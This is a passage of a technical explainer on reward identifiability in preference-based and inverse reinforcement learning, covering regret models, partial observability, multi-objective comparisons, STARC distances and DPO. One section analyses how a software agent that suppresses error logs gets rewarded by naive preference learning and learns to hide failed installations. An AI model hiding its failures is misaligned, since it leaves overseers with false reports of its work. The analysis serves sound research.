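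The theorem does not say that the answers determine the rewards. An r_win of 1,000 would give the same noise-free answers as 11. Logistic noise with a known β adds the size of each regret, and since the top segments have zero regret, no constant is left undetermined. The answers then determine A\*, but many reward functions share the same A\*. Take any function V on states that is zero at terminal states, and define

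R(s, a, s′) = A\*(s, a) + V(s) − γV(s′).

Under this reward, an action's reward plus the discounted V of the next state is A\*(s, a) + V(s). The best action in each state has an advantage of zero, so the maximum of this sum over actions is V(s). V is therefore the optimal value function, and A\* is still the optimal advantage. This holds for any V and any discount factor below 1, so potential shaping and the discount factor remain undetermined. The grid world's reward of −1 per step can't be told apart from a reward of 0 for each step towards the goal and −2 for each step away.

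The theorem also assumes that people recognise optimal behaviour, which is harder for someone who doesn't know the task well. And it assumes they ignore luck, so that buying a lottery ticket at bad odds counts as a mistake even if the ticket wins. Knox and colleagues think people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that instructions or the interface can influence which they judge. If people consider the start and end states but still favour lucky outcomes, the gamble again becomes unidentifiable without noise.

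*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) describes a model with a weaker assumption, that people judge a segment by its summed reward plus a value V for its last state, where V need not be correct. This makes it harder to separate what a person wants from what she expects. Suppose all the segments start in the same state and the environment is deterministic. Adding Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to each step's reward and subtracting Φ from V then leaves every comparison unchanged, because Φ cancels everywhere except at the shared start. If she prefers segments that end with the robot near a charging station, she may want the robot to be there, or she may expect it to do something useful once it has charged.

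### How well the regret model fits people

Knox and colleagues tested both models on the delivery-van task described earlier. Participants were shown the rewards as dollar amounts, drove the van, and then each compared 40–50 pairs of segments. After removing people who seemed to misunderstand the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

They used the true rewards to predict these answers, fitting only the scale. The average loss was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for summed reward, compared with 0.69 for guessing. These losses mean that the regret model gave the observed answers a typical probability of about 57%, and summed reward about 54%. The improvement is small, and both models leave most of the variation in the answers unexplained. In a more direct test, which held the difference in summed reward constant, the change in state value from start to end still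 correlated with people's choices, at about 0.3.

Knox and colleagues then split the preferences into equal parts and learned a reward function from each part. With about 180 preferences or more, both models always led to near-optimal policies, though the regret model's policies were almost always slightly better. With 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model reached near-optimal performance more often.

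They also generated 100 random delivery tasks and trained each model on simulated answers generated by that same model. The regret model reached near-optimal performance in more tasks at every dataset size, with and without noise. This suggests that regret-based answers would be more informative if people gave them, but the simulation can't show whether people do. The human study is better evidence of how people answer, although its participants knew the rewards and were told to maximise them. Annotators who judge by their own wishes may answer differently.

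The regret model is also harder to fit, because V\* and Q\* depend on the reward function that the learner is trying to find, so each candidate reward would require solving the task again. Knox and colleagues avoid this by choosing a set of policies in advance and calculating how much of each reward feature each policy collects. They can then quickly compute every policy's value for any candidate feature weights, and they estimate V\* with a smoothed maximum of these values.

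### Mistaking advantage for reward

Developers usually fit the summed-reward model, regardless of how people actually judge. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2024) examines what this procedure learns when people judge by regret. Under both models, the answers depend on a function g summed over the steps of each segment, where g is the reward in the summed-reward model and A\* in the regret model. Fitting g to regret-based answers therefore gives an approximation of A\*, which the developer then uses as a reward function.

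If the approximation is exact, this is harmless. A\* is the true expected reward after potential shaping with Φ = V\*, so it has the same optimal policies. It also makes training easier, because the best action in each state has a reward of 0 and every other action has a negative reward. An agent can act optimally by picking the action with the highest immediate reward, whatever the discount factor. In simulations, a standard training algorithm learned faster from A\*, and from an approximation of it based on 100,000 noise-free answers, than from the true reward. Choosing the action with the highest learned value worked better still and needed no further training.

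The problem is that comparisons of equal-length segments leave a constant undetermined. In the grid world, A\* is 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away. Suppose the learned function is higher than A\* by c everywhere. A step forward and a step back then give a total reward of 2c − 2. If c is 0.5, the total is −1, so the agent heads for the goal. If c is 1.5, the total is 1, so without discounting, an agent trained on this function goes back and forth forever.

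A negative constant does no harm here, but it does in a task that the best policy would continue indefinitely, such as keeping a pole balanced. Each further step then lowers the total reward, so the agent does better by letting the pole fall.

Knox and colleagues predicted this pattern from the best loop in each task, and 1,080 training runs supported the prediction. They could not say in advance whether the best loop would be positive or negative, so a developer can't rely on the error being harmless. As with summed reward, the remedy is to include time after the task ends, which moves the highest learned value in each state towards zero. This greatly improved performance in 30 small grid worlds but didn't remove the bias completely. The constant has no effect on an agent that just picks the action with the highest learned value.

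Knox and colleagues apply the same idea to language models. Developers fit a reward to single responses, then train the model to maximise the reward of each response separately, even when it will be used in long conversations. This amounts to setting the discount factor to zero, which is hard to justify if the fitted function is a reward. If it is an advantage, maximising it one response at a time is correct, since the advantage already includes the effect on the rest of the conversation. But for the fitted function to be an advantage, annotators must judge how each response affects what comes later, and the paper offers no evidence that they do.

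### When people see only part of what happened

People can also misjudge a segment because they can't see everything in it. Lang and colleagues assume that a person sees only some observations o, such as a log file, and forms a belief about which sequence of states produced them. She then compares the returns she expects, with logistic noise. If B(s | o) is the probability she gives to sequence s after seeing o, her expected return is

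(BG)(o) = the sum over s of B(s | o)·G(s).

With unlimited answers and a known β, we can learn BG up to a constant. If G and G̃ produce the same answers, then BG̃ and BG differ by the same constant c for every observation. Beliefs add up to one, so B leaves a constant unchanged, and G′ = G̃ − G − c must satisfy BG′ = 0. This means that G′ must average to zero under the person's beliefs, whatever she sees. G′ must also be a return function that some reward function can produce. Lang and colleagues write these two conditions as G′ ∈ ker B ∩ im Γ and prove that, apart from adding a constant, changes of this form are the only undetectable ones (Theorem 5.2).

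In one of their examples, a software agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit for programming graphics chips. It can also suppress error messages, so that a failed attempt leaves no trace in the log. In the next table, the penalty for hiding a failure is 1. The last column gives an alternative return function, discussed below.

| What the agent does after installing the drivers | What the log shows | True return | Alternative return |
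|---|---|---|---|
| Installs CUDA, errors visible | Drivers and CUDA installed | 11 | −9 |
| Installs CUDA, errors suppressed | Drivers and CUDA installed | 11 | 31 |
| Fails to install CUDA, errors visible | Drivers installed, CUDA error | −4 | −4 |
| Fails to install CUDA, errors suppressed | Drivers installed | −5 | −5 |
| Stops | Drivers installed | 1 | 1 |

Suppose an attempt succeeds half the time. Leaving errors visible has an expected return of 3.5, compared with 3 for suppressing them and 1 for stopping. Suppose also that when the log mentions only the drivers, the person thinks a hidden failure and a decision to stop are equally likely. She values this log at (−5 + 1)/2 = −2, which is better than a visible failure at −4. A learner that treats her answers as comparisons of actual returns scores suppressing errors at (11 − 2)/2 = 4.5, above the 3.5 for leaving them visible, and trains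 the agent to hide its failures.

Modelling her beliefs correctly removes this mistake but not all of the ambiguity. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If she thinks both are equally likely, we can learn only the average of the two returns from her answers. Returns of −9 and 31 average 11, just like the true ones, so she would answer every question the same way. But with these alternative returns, suppressing errors has an expected return of 13, and leaving them visible has an expected return of −6.5. Unlike potential shaping, this ambiguity changes the best policy.

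In a second example, the person's uncertainty does no lasting damage. The agent installs Python and may then try to install NumPy, a Python library, whose installation is silent when it succeeds. A log that mentions only Python could mean that the agent stopped or that it quietly installed NumPy. Her answers give only a weighted average of the two returns, but we can work out the return for stopping from other logs:

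return for Python alone = return for Python, then a NumPy failure − return for an immediate NumPy failure + return for doing nothing.

The equation holds because a return is the sum of the rewards for the states visited, and the same states appear equally often on both sides. Once we know the return for Python alone, we can work out the return for a silent success from the average. This resolves the ambiguity here only because rewards add up.

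Lang and colleagues tested learning with correct beliefs in four simulated settings based on these examples. Ordinary learning found the optimal policy in none of them, but the belief-aware version found it in three. They attribute one of these three successes to luck, because the theory predicted that ambiguity would remain.

To use this method in practice, we would need to know what people believe after each observation. If no ambiguity remains, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the learned returns (Theorem 5.4). But nobody forms beliefs about every detail of a complex environment, so Lang and colleagues suggest modelling people's expectations about the features that affect reward.

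### Preferences that no sum of rewards represents

All the models above assume that people base their judgements on a sum of step rewards. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions do not imply this. These conditions give each trajectory a utility but allow any ordering of the trajectories, so rewards that depend only on the current step require a further axiom.

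Suppose a van can deliver a lock and its only key. Delivering both has a utility of 1, and delivering one or neither has a utility of 0. With β = 1, people choose both items over the lock alone 73.1% of the time, but they are indifferent between the key alone and nothing. Summing a fixed reward for each item cannot produce both results, because the key would then add the same amount with or without the lock.

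Adding information to the state can solve this. If the state records whether the lock has arrived, the key can earn a reward only once the lock is there. But this creates more states, and therefore more rewards to learn.

Such preferences can also arise from combining ordinary ones. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) considers objectives that discount the future at different rates. If two objectives start with equal weight and have discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, the second has about 19 times the weight of the first after five steps. A reward function with one discount factor can't reproduce this shift unless the reward also depends on the past.

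An alternative is to approximate the trajectory utility with step rewards. Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025) present an efficient algorithm for this in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback*. They measure the error by how much worse the resulting policy is than the best one.

If each return is within ε of the true utility, the policy with the highest expected return loses at most 2ε in expected utility compared with the best policy. For the van, the closest fit gives each item a reward of 0.5, with a constant of −0.25. The returns are then −0.25 for nothing, 0.25 for one item and 0.75 for both, so each is off by 0.25 and the loss can't exceed 0.5. Suppose the van can either deliver the lock for certain or take a route that delivers both items 40% of the time and nothing otherwise. The expected returns are 0.25 and 0.15, so the agent delivers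 the lock, which is useless on its own, and loses 0.4 in expected utility.

### Letting people call two options incomparable

Drago and colleagues also drop the assumption that people can rank every pair of trajectories. Someone who cares about both speed and safety may find that neither of two drives is better overall. Several utilities, one for each objective, can represent such preferences. One drive is then preferred to another only if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Finding the smallest number of utilities needed is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

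Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, turn this idea into a preference model with four answers: the first option, the second, indifferent or incomparable. Each answer has a score, and its probability is proportional to e raised to that score. For two objectives, let d₁ and d₂ be the first option's lead on each. The scores are

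- first option: (d₁ + d₂)/2
- second option: −(d₁ + d₂)/2
- indifferent: a
- incomparable: κ|d₁ − d₂|/√2 + b

Here a and b are baselines, and κ measures how strongly conflict between the objectives makes people call options incomparable.

Set a = 1, b = 0 and κ = √2. If one drive leads by 2 on speed and trails by 2 on safety, people call the pair incomparable 92% of the time. If the drives are equal on both, people call them equal 48% of the time and incomparable 17%. With forced choices, both pairs would split 50–50, so only the extra answers show the conflict. When people do choose a drive, they choose the first with the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability for d₁ + d₂, so under this model, discarding the other answers loses information about the conflict but doesn't bias the estimate of the total.

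The answers determine the total lead, but determine the difference between the leads only up to scale and sign. Leads of 3 and 1 give the same answers as leads of 5 and −1 with κ a third as large, although one option is better on both objectives only in the first case. Even if κ is known, we can't tell from the answers which objective is which.

With three objectives, more sets of utilities fit the same answers, because the model depends only on the total and spread of the leads. For example, leads of 3, 0 and 0 have the same total and spread as leads of about 2.73, −0.73 and 1. Drago and colleagues prove that with three or more objectives, infinitely many rotations of the utilities leave every answer unchanged (Theorem 3.5), assuming that the utilities are linear in known features and the comparisons are varied enough.

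The policy that is best for the total is always recoverable. With two objectives, a developer who sets κ at least as high as its true value also gets policies that are optimal for some weighting of the true objectives, but may miss those that strongly favour one objective. With three objectives, the policies learned for weightings close enough to equal are Pareto optimal, meaning no other policy is at least as good on every true objective and better on one. Beyond that range, the guarantee is only approximate, and it weakens as the weights move further from equal.

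Fitting the model is also harder than fitting Bradley–Terry. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that treats conflict sensibly has a convex loss (Proposition 2.1), so training may settle on a solution that is not the best fit. The model assumes that people call options incomparable because their objectives conflict. If an annotator calls two clips incomparable because one is unclear, the model will wrongly attribute her answer to conflicting objectives.

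## How does this compare with recovering a reward from demonstrations?

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning infer a reward function from what someone does in a task, and they found early on that many reward functions make the observed policy optimal. Ng and Russell (2000) call this problem degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The simplest of these reward functions gives every state the same reward, which makes all policies equally good and so fits any demonstration.

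Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate Ng and Russell's test for rewards that depend only on the state. A policy π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here P_π and P_a are the transition probabilities under the policy π and under action a, and (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the value of following π from each state. The inequality therefore requires the next state under π to be at least as valuable, on average, as the next state under a. If R is constant, the left side is zero and every policy satisfies the inequality.

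Ng and Russell suggest picking the reward function that favours the demonstrated policy by the widest margin. This excludes constant rewards, but it doesn't add information about the true rewards. In the three-state task from earlier, the long route has rewards of 1 and 2, the shortcut has a reward of 2, and γ is 0.9. Suppose someone always takes the long route. If rewards must lie between −3 and 3, the margin is widest when both rewards on the long route are 3 and the shortcut's reward is −3. That puts the long route ahead by 8.7, when the true gap is 0.8.

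Potential shaping is another source of ambiguity. It subtracts Φ(s) from the value of every action available in state s, so the best action there stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). They also proved that, apart from positive scaling, no other change to the reward preserves the best actions in every task.

Many other changes leave the best route unchanged in one particular task. For example, the long route is still best if the shortcut's reward is lowered from 2 to −1,000. But if the agent gets stuck in the middle state and earns nothing more there, the shortcut is better under the original rewards, earning 2 rather than 1, while going to the middle is still better under the altered rewards.

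### What each kind of demonstrator reveals

Skalse and colleagues show that if a demonstrator's policy in a known task is optimal and takes each optimal action with positive probability, a learner can infer only which actions the reward function makes optimal (Theorem 3.2). In the three-state task, any reward function that gives the long route the higher return fits.

The assumption that the demonstrator sometimes takes every optimal action rules out constant rewards, because under a constant reward such a demonstrator would sometimes take the shortcut. The assumption is demanding, but Skalse and colleagues point out that violating it is fairly harmless. If someone has two equally good routes and always takes the same one out of habit, the learner wrongly infers that the other is worse, but the policy it learns is still optimal.

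A demonstrator who makes mistakes can reveal more. A Boltzmann-rational policy takes each action with probability proportional to e raised to β times its optimal advantage, A\*. The best action has an advantage of zero, so

A\*(s, a) = (1/β) log(probability of a / probability of the best action).

With β = 1, such a demonstrator takes the shortcut 31.0% of the time. The odds of taking the shortcut rather than the long route are therefore 0.449 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 0.449 is −0.8, which is the shortcut's reward minus the long route's.

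An entropy-regularised policy maximises expected return plus a bonus for acting unpredictably, so it favours states that offer several good actions. If there were two equally good ways from the middle to the goal, an entropy-regularised demonstrator with β = 1 would take the long route 80.6% of the time. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator would still take it 69.0% of the time, because the second way doesn't raise the best achievable return.

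Despite this difference, both policies determine the reward function up to potential shaping and redistribution over next states (Theorem 3.3).

Redistribution keeps each action's average reward the same. The gamble with even chances of 11 or −10 has an average reward of 0.5, as it would with rewards of 1 for winning and 0 for losing, or −99 for winning and 100 for losing. A demonstrator has to choose before knowing the outcome, so only the average affects the choice.

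Even knowing the exact value of every action would not remove this ambiguity. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following some fixed policy. The average reward of a in s equals Q(s, a) minus γ times the average Q-value of the next state and action. The Q-values and the average rewards therefore determine each other, but neither determines how an average splits between outcomes (Theorem 3.1). Optimal, Boltzmann-rational and entropy-regularised policies can all be computed from Q-values, so observing them can't remove the ambiguity either.

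### Demonstrations and comparisons side by side

Noise plays the same role in demonstrations as in comparisons. If the probability of a mistake depends in a known way on how much worse the chosen action is, the demonstrator's mistakes reveal the size of that gap. But a demonstrator who makes a random mistake 10% of the time, no matter how bad the mistake is, reveals no more about the reward than an optimal one.

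The next table assumes that β is known where there is noise. The last column shows what each source reveals about the gamble when r_win is 11 and the learner already knows that the safe action gives 0.

| Data | Changes the data can't detect | What the data show about the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy | Any that keep the same actions optimal | The average reward is above 0 |
| Boltzmann-rational or entropy-regularised policy | Potential shaping; redistribution over next states | The average reward is 0.5 |
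| Noise-free comparisons of complete trajectories | At least positive scaling, shaping with equal potentials at all starting states, and changes to unreachable steps | Winning is better than safety, and safety is better than losing |
| Bradley–Terry comparisons of complete trajectories | Shaping with equal potentials at all starting states; changes to unreachable steps | Winning gives 11 and losing gives −10 |
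| Bradley–Terry comparisons of segments of any length | Changes to impossible steps | The same, and also that safety gives 0 |

Optimal demonstrations are always enough to find an optimal policy in the same task, since they show one. Noise-free comparisons may not be enough, because they don't reveal whether the gamble is worth taking. But the demonstrations can't show which of the remaining actions is second best.

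Bradley–Terry comparisons of segments distinguish rewards that no demonstration can, for two reasons. People compare segments after the outcome is known, so they can judge winning against losing directly, which reveals any redistribution of reward. Segments can also stop anywhere, so comparing segments that end in different states reveals the potentials. A demonstrator never makes either kind of choice; in the gamble, for example, they can't choose to win rather than lose.

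### When combining sources helps

Developers often have both demonstrations and comparisons. Two sources together leave less ambiguity than either alone if each detects a change in the reward that the other misses (Theorem 4.1). The proof uses a change that only the second source detects. The first source alone can't rule out that change, but the combined data can.

For example, exact Q-values and exact returns of complete trajectories together determine the reward of every reachable step. On these steps, Q-values alone determine the reward up to redistribution, and returns alone determine it up to some shaping. Suppose a change to the reward leaves both the same. On reachable steps, it must have the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to preserve the returns, and it must average zero for every action to preserve the Q-values. Φ(s) must then equal γ times the average Φ of the next state. Because γ is below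 1, this is possible only if Φ is zero everywhere; otherwise its largest absolute value would have to be smaller than itself. The reward of every reachable step is therefore unchanged.

If Bradley–Terry comparisons of complete trajectories were unlimited, recordings of a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator would add no information about the reward. The recordings leave shaping, redistribution and the rewards of unreachable steps undetermined, which includes everything the comparisons leave undetermined. With a limited number of comparisons, the recordings could still reduce estimation error.

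The result changes if the demonstrator can start in places that the compared trajectories never reach, such as the side room in the earlier example. The demonstrations then provide some information about the room's rewards, which the comparisons leave arbitrary. But Skalse and colleagues observe that most data sources have similar ambiguities when the task stays the same, and suggest collecting data from several tasks instead.

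### Watching someone in several environments

Amin and Singh distinguish ambiguity that no experiment can remove, such as the scale of the reward, from ambiguity that arises because one environment offers too few choices. In one of their mazes, an agent always takes a shortest path to square x. It may care only about x, or it may also like square y and pass through it when y lies on a shortest path. Moving the walls can force the agent to choose between the two squares.

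Suppose the experimenter can choose any transition probabilities, and the agent always acts optimally for the same unknown reward on states. Amin and Singh prove that the experimenter can then recover any non-constant reward function up to positive scaling and a constant shift, to any desired precision (Theorem 4). Their algorithm has two stages:

1. Pair up the states. In each pair, let the agent either stay where it is or move to the other state. Its choices show which is better, so each environment halves the candidates for the best state. Find the worst state in the same way.
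2. In every other state, let the agent either stay forever or take a gamble that leads permanently to the best state with probability q and to the worst state otherwise. Adjust q by repeated halving until the agent is nearly indifferent.

The second stage is the von Neumann–Morgenstern method for measuring utility, with lotteries built into the environment. Each environment can test all the states at once, so 24 are enough to measure the rewards of 100 states to within about 0.001 of the range between best and worst.

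Few experimenters have this much control. Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only move walls in a 10 × 10 maze, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With a single maze, even the best method they tried misjudged some square by more than 5. They report that it was effective to choose a sequence of mazes to rule out as many reward functions as possible. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) also found that combining behaviour from several tasks reduces ambiguity.

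Entropy-regularised demonstrators can require far fewer environments. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that two environments determine the reward up to a constant if they are different enough, and that two different discount factors can do the same. To see why, take a reward r that depends only on the state and action. A policy π is entropy-regularised optimal for r exactly when some function V on states satisfies

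r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ × (average V of the next state).

With one environment, any choice of V gives a reward function that fits the demonstrations. A second environment gives another equation for the same r, with its own policy and its own V. Setting the two expressions for r equal gives one equation for each state and action, with only two unknowns for each state. In tasks that never end, the reward is determined up to a constant exactly when these equations determine both V's up to additive constants, with one constant determining the other.

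In the three-state task, observing a demonstrator under two discount factors determines only part of the reward. With β = 1, the demonstrator takes the long route 69.0% of the time if γ is 0.9, and 50% of the time if γ is 0.5. If the long route's rewards are r₁ and r₂ and the shortcut's is r₃, then r₁ + 0.9r₂ − r₃ = 0.8 and r₁ + 0.5r₂ − r₃ = 0. Subtracting gives r₂ = 2, so r₃ is 1 higher than r₁. But we can still add the same amount to both r₁ and r₃ without changing the demonstrator's choices, because the demonstrator has to take one of those two steps. Two discount factors are therefore not enough if the agent's actions have too little influence on where it goes.

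An experimenter can't easily change someone's discount factor, but may be able to find two people who want the same thing and differ in patience. In *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland and colleagues (2022) study experts who share a reward function but may have different discount factors and face different transition probabilities. The same pair of equations applies, with each expert's own γ, and so does the condition for recovering the reward up to a constant.

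A time limit can also help, because a person with one step left faces a different problem from a person with ten. Cao and colleagues give necessary and sufficient conditions for recovering a reward that doesn't change over time from tasks with a time limit, generalising results by Kim and colleagues (2021). Recovery can fail if, for example, an agent on a chessboard must move to a neighbouring square at each step, so that it alternates between black and white. Adding 1 to the reward for every step that starts on a black square then raises the total reward of all routes of the same length from the same square equally, so demonstrations can't reveal the change. If the agent may also stay where it is, the added reward favours staying on black over moving away, and the reward can be recovered up to a constant.

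### Using the reward in a new environment

Data from more environments is especially valuable when someone plans to use the learned reward in a new one. Skalse and colleagues prove that redistribution can make the learned reward useless in an environment that differs only slightly from the old one (Theorem 4.2). If an action's transition probabilities have changed, then for any value we choose, some reward function fits the old data and gives the action that expected reward in the new environment.

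Suppose the chance of winning the gamble rises from 50% to 51%. The true expected reward rises from 0.5 to 0.71. But rewards of −5,024.5 for winning and 5,025.5 for losing also average 0.5 at even odds, and at 51% they average −100. An agent trained on these rewards would refuse the improved gamble. The general proof uses the same method. Setting the old average and the desired new average gives two linear equations in the rewards of the next states, and these always have a solution when the two probability distributions differ.

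The result applies to anything computed from Q-values, which includes all three kinds of demonstrator. It doesn't apply to Bradley–Terry comparisons of complete trajectories, because those comparisons determine how much better winning is than losing.

The theorem shows which rewards can fit the data, but few learning algorithms would produce rewards this extreme. It also requires rewards that depend on the next state. Without that dependence, reward can't be redistributed among next states, but potential shaping can still lead the agent to choose the wrong route in a new environment. In the three-state task, rewards of 5.5 and −3 for the long route and 2 for the shortcut fit as well as the true ones. Suppose that in the new environment, the long route's first action leads straight to the goal half the time. The long route's true expected return falls to 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 2 = 1.9, which is less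 than the shortcut's 2. Under the learned rewards, its expected return is 5.5 − 0.5 × 0.9 × 3 = 4.15, so the agent still takes the long route.

### When the way people plan is unknown

All of these results assume that the learner knows how the demonstrator turns a reward function into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, a rule that takes any reward function and returns a policy. An observer who sees the policy p(R) has to infer both R and p.

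Without restrictions on p, any reward function fits any policy (Theorem 1), because p could be a rule that returns the observed policy whatever the reward. Someone who always takes the long route might prefer it and plan well. She might instead prefer the shortcut but plan so badly that she always picks the worst option, or she might have no preference and act out of habit. Seeing her in more environments doesn't help, since each explanation can be extended to cover whatever she does there.

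Choosing the simplest explanation of someone's behavior doesn't reliably recover her reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann treat an explanation as a planner paired with a reward function, and measure its complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits the person's policy can be used to compute that policy, so the pair can't be much simpler than the policy itself. But some absurd pairs are barely more complex than the policy. One combines a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else with a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function also adds almost nothing to the program, so we can't reliably use simplicity to distinguish what someone wants from its exact opposite.

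Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation we would consider reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify every human bias in detail. For example, it would have to account for why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This part is a conjecture. The proofs also depend on the programming language, since one could design a language in which the reasonable explanation is very short. Even if the conjecture is false, the sign reversal remains a problem.

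In science, such ambiguity is often harmless. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post, points out that if two physical theories always make the same predictions, we can use either. But a machine that maximises a person's supposed reward will do opposite things depending on whether it learned the reward or its negative. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they plan, which observation alone can't supply. They think people share such assumptions, because people often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational.

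The argument carries over to comparisons if we place no restrictions on how people make errors. A rule that turns a reward function into answer probabilities takes the place of the planner. If a person picks A over B 73% of the time, A may be better by 1, with answers that follow the Bradley–Terry model at β = 1. A may instead be worse by 1, if the person tends to pick the worse option (β = −1). Or the rewards may be equal, and the person may pick A 73% of the time out of habit. Comparing A and B with a third option can't rule out the second explanation, because it gives the same answer probabilities as the first for every comparison.

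The weak assumption from earlier, that people choose the better option in a comparison more than half the time, rules out both the reversed explanation and the habit. The same assumption about demonstrations would be that people choose the best action more often than any other. That is harder to believe, because acting well can require planning many steps ahead. Someone who plays chess badly may still prefer winning to losing, because comparing two finished trajectories requires only judging how they went.

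Comparisons don't avoid the problem entirely, because people's judgements also have systematic biases. Suppose annotators choose the longer of two equally accurate summaries 60% of the time. With β = 1, the Bradley–Terry model gives the longer summary an extra reward of 0.41. The annotators may value the extra length or may be mistaking it for quality. More comparisons of the same kind would show the same 60%, so a developer training a model on the learned reward has to decide which explanation to believe.

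## When is a partly recovered reward good enough to use?

Many reward functions usually fit the data equally well, and whether this matters depends on the intended use. The next table lists common uses and the data that would be enough for each.

| Use | What we need to know | Data that would be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the best known outcome | Order | Noise-free comparisons |
| Choosing between gambles | Ratios between gaps | Comparisons of lotteries |
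| Ranking policies in the same task | Expected returns, up to scale and shift | Bradley–Terry comparisons of complete trajectories, even if β is unknown |
| Training against a penalty of fixed strength | Sizes of gaps | The same, with a known β |
| Finding the best policy under new transition probabilities | Rewards up to scale and shaping, for every step that can occur there | Bradley–Terry comparisons of complete trajectories that include all those steps |
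| Finding the best policy under a new discount factor | Rewards of single steps, up to scale | Bradley–Terry comparisons of segments of any length |

Finding an optimal policy in the original task is one of the less demanding uses of a partly recovered reward. Skalse and colleagues find that almost all the data sources they study provide enough information for it. The main exception is noise-free comparisons, as in the earlier gamble example.

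### Ranking policies

Two reward functions rank all policies the same way in a given task exactly when potential shaping, redistribution over next states and positive scaling turn one into the other (Skalse and Abate, Theorem 26).

No other change preserves the ranking, by an argument like the earlier one for lotteries. We can mix policies at random, like outcomes in a lottery, so a ranking of all policies determines their expected returns up to positive scaling and a constant shift. Only shaping and redistribution can change the step rewards without changing the differences between those returns.

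Two reward functions that fail this test may still be close enough in practice. Skalse and Abate therefore define a family of distances between reward functions, called STARC metrics. One way to compute such a distance has three steps:

1. Choose any policy and calculate each state's value V under it. Replace each step's reward with the average of R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) − V(s) over next states, which removes the effects of shaping and redistribution.
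2. Divide the results by their overall size, which removes the effect of scaling.
3. Take half the straight-line distance between the two results.

In the three-state task, the long route has rewards of 1 and 2, the shortcut has a reward of 2, and γ is 0.9. If the chosen policy takes the long route, the first step of the calculation gives 0, 0 and −0.8. The shaped rewards of 5.5, −3 and 2 give the same three numbers, so their distance from the true rewards is zero. Rewards of 0, 1 and 1 rank the two routes the wrong way round, and they give 0, 0 and 0.1. Dividing each set of numbers by its size turns −0.8 into −1 and 0.1 into 1, so the distance is 1, the largest possible.

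A small distance between the learned and true rewards guarantees a small loss when a developer switches to a policy that scores at least as high as the old one under the learned reward. The loss in true expected return is at most the distance, times the difference in true expected return between the best and worst policies, times a constant that depends on the task. If the distance is large, at least one such switch causes a large loss.

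### Responses to the same prompt

Comparing only responses to the same prompt leaves a separate constant undetermined for each prompt. If r(x, y) is the reward for response y to prompt x, then r(x, y) + f(x) fits the comparisons equally well for any function f.

This ambiguity has no effect on the KL-penalised training objective described earlier. If λ is the strength of the penalty (previously τ) and π_ref is the reference model, the policy that maximises this objective is

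π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ) over all responses. To check this, we can rewrite the objective for each prompt as λ log Z(x) minus λ times the KL divergence of the trained model from this policy. The first term doesn't depend on the trained model, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when the two are equal.

Adding f(x) to the reward multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(f(x)/λ), so this factor cancels. Suppose the reference model gives a good response 25% of the time and a worse one 75% of the time, with rewards of 2 and 1. With λ = 1, the best policy gives the good response 47.5% of the time. Rewards of 12 and 11 lead to the same policy.

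DPO relies on this cancellation. Solving the formula for the reward gives

r(x, y) = λ log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + λ log Z(x).

Computing Z(x) would require a sum over every possible response, which isn't feasible. But Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it drops out of the difference between two responses:

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = λ log(π(y₁ | x)/π_ref(y₁ | x)) − λ log(π(y₂ | x)/π_ref(y₂ | x)).

DPO puts this difference into the Bradley–Terry model and adjusts the language model's own probabilities to fit the answers. The fitted model implies a reward of λ log(π/π_ref) for each response, where each prompt's constant is chosen so that Z(x) = 1. In the example, the implied rewards are 0.64 and −0.36, which have the correct gap of 1.

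The constants matter when a developer compares rewards across prompts. Suppose a second prompt has responses with true rewards of 5 and 4 and the same reference probabilities. Their implied rewards are also 0.64 and −0.36. A developer who discards every response with a negative implied reward would discard the response worth 4 and keep the one worth 2. The constants can also matter in a conversation, where a model's response influences the next prompt.

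### Scale and the strength of the penalty

Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty strength λ. In the example, either change raises the share of good responses from 47.5% to 71.1%. With a fixed λ, two reward functions that rank all policies in the same order can therefore produce different trained models.

The annotators' error rate affects training in the same way. If the annotators have β = 2 and the developer assumes β = 1, the learned gap is 2 instead of 1, and the trained model again gives the good response 71.1% of the time. Annotators who make fewer errors therefore move the model further from the reference, even if their preferences are the same.

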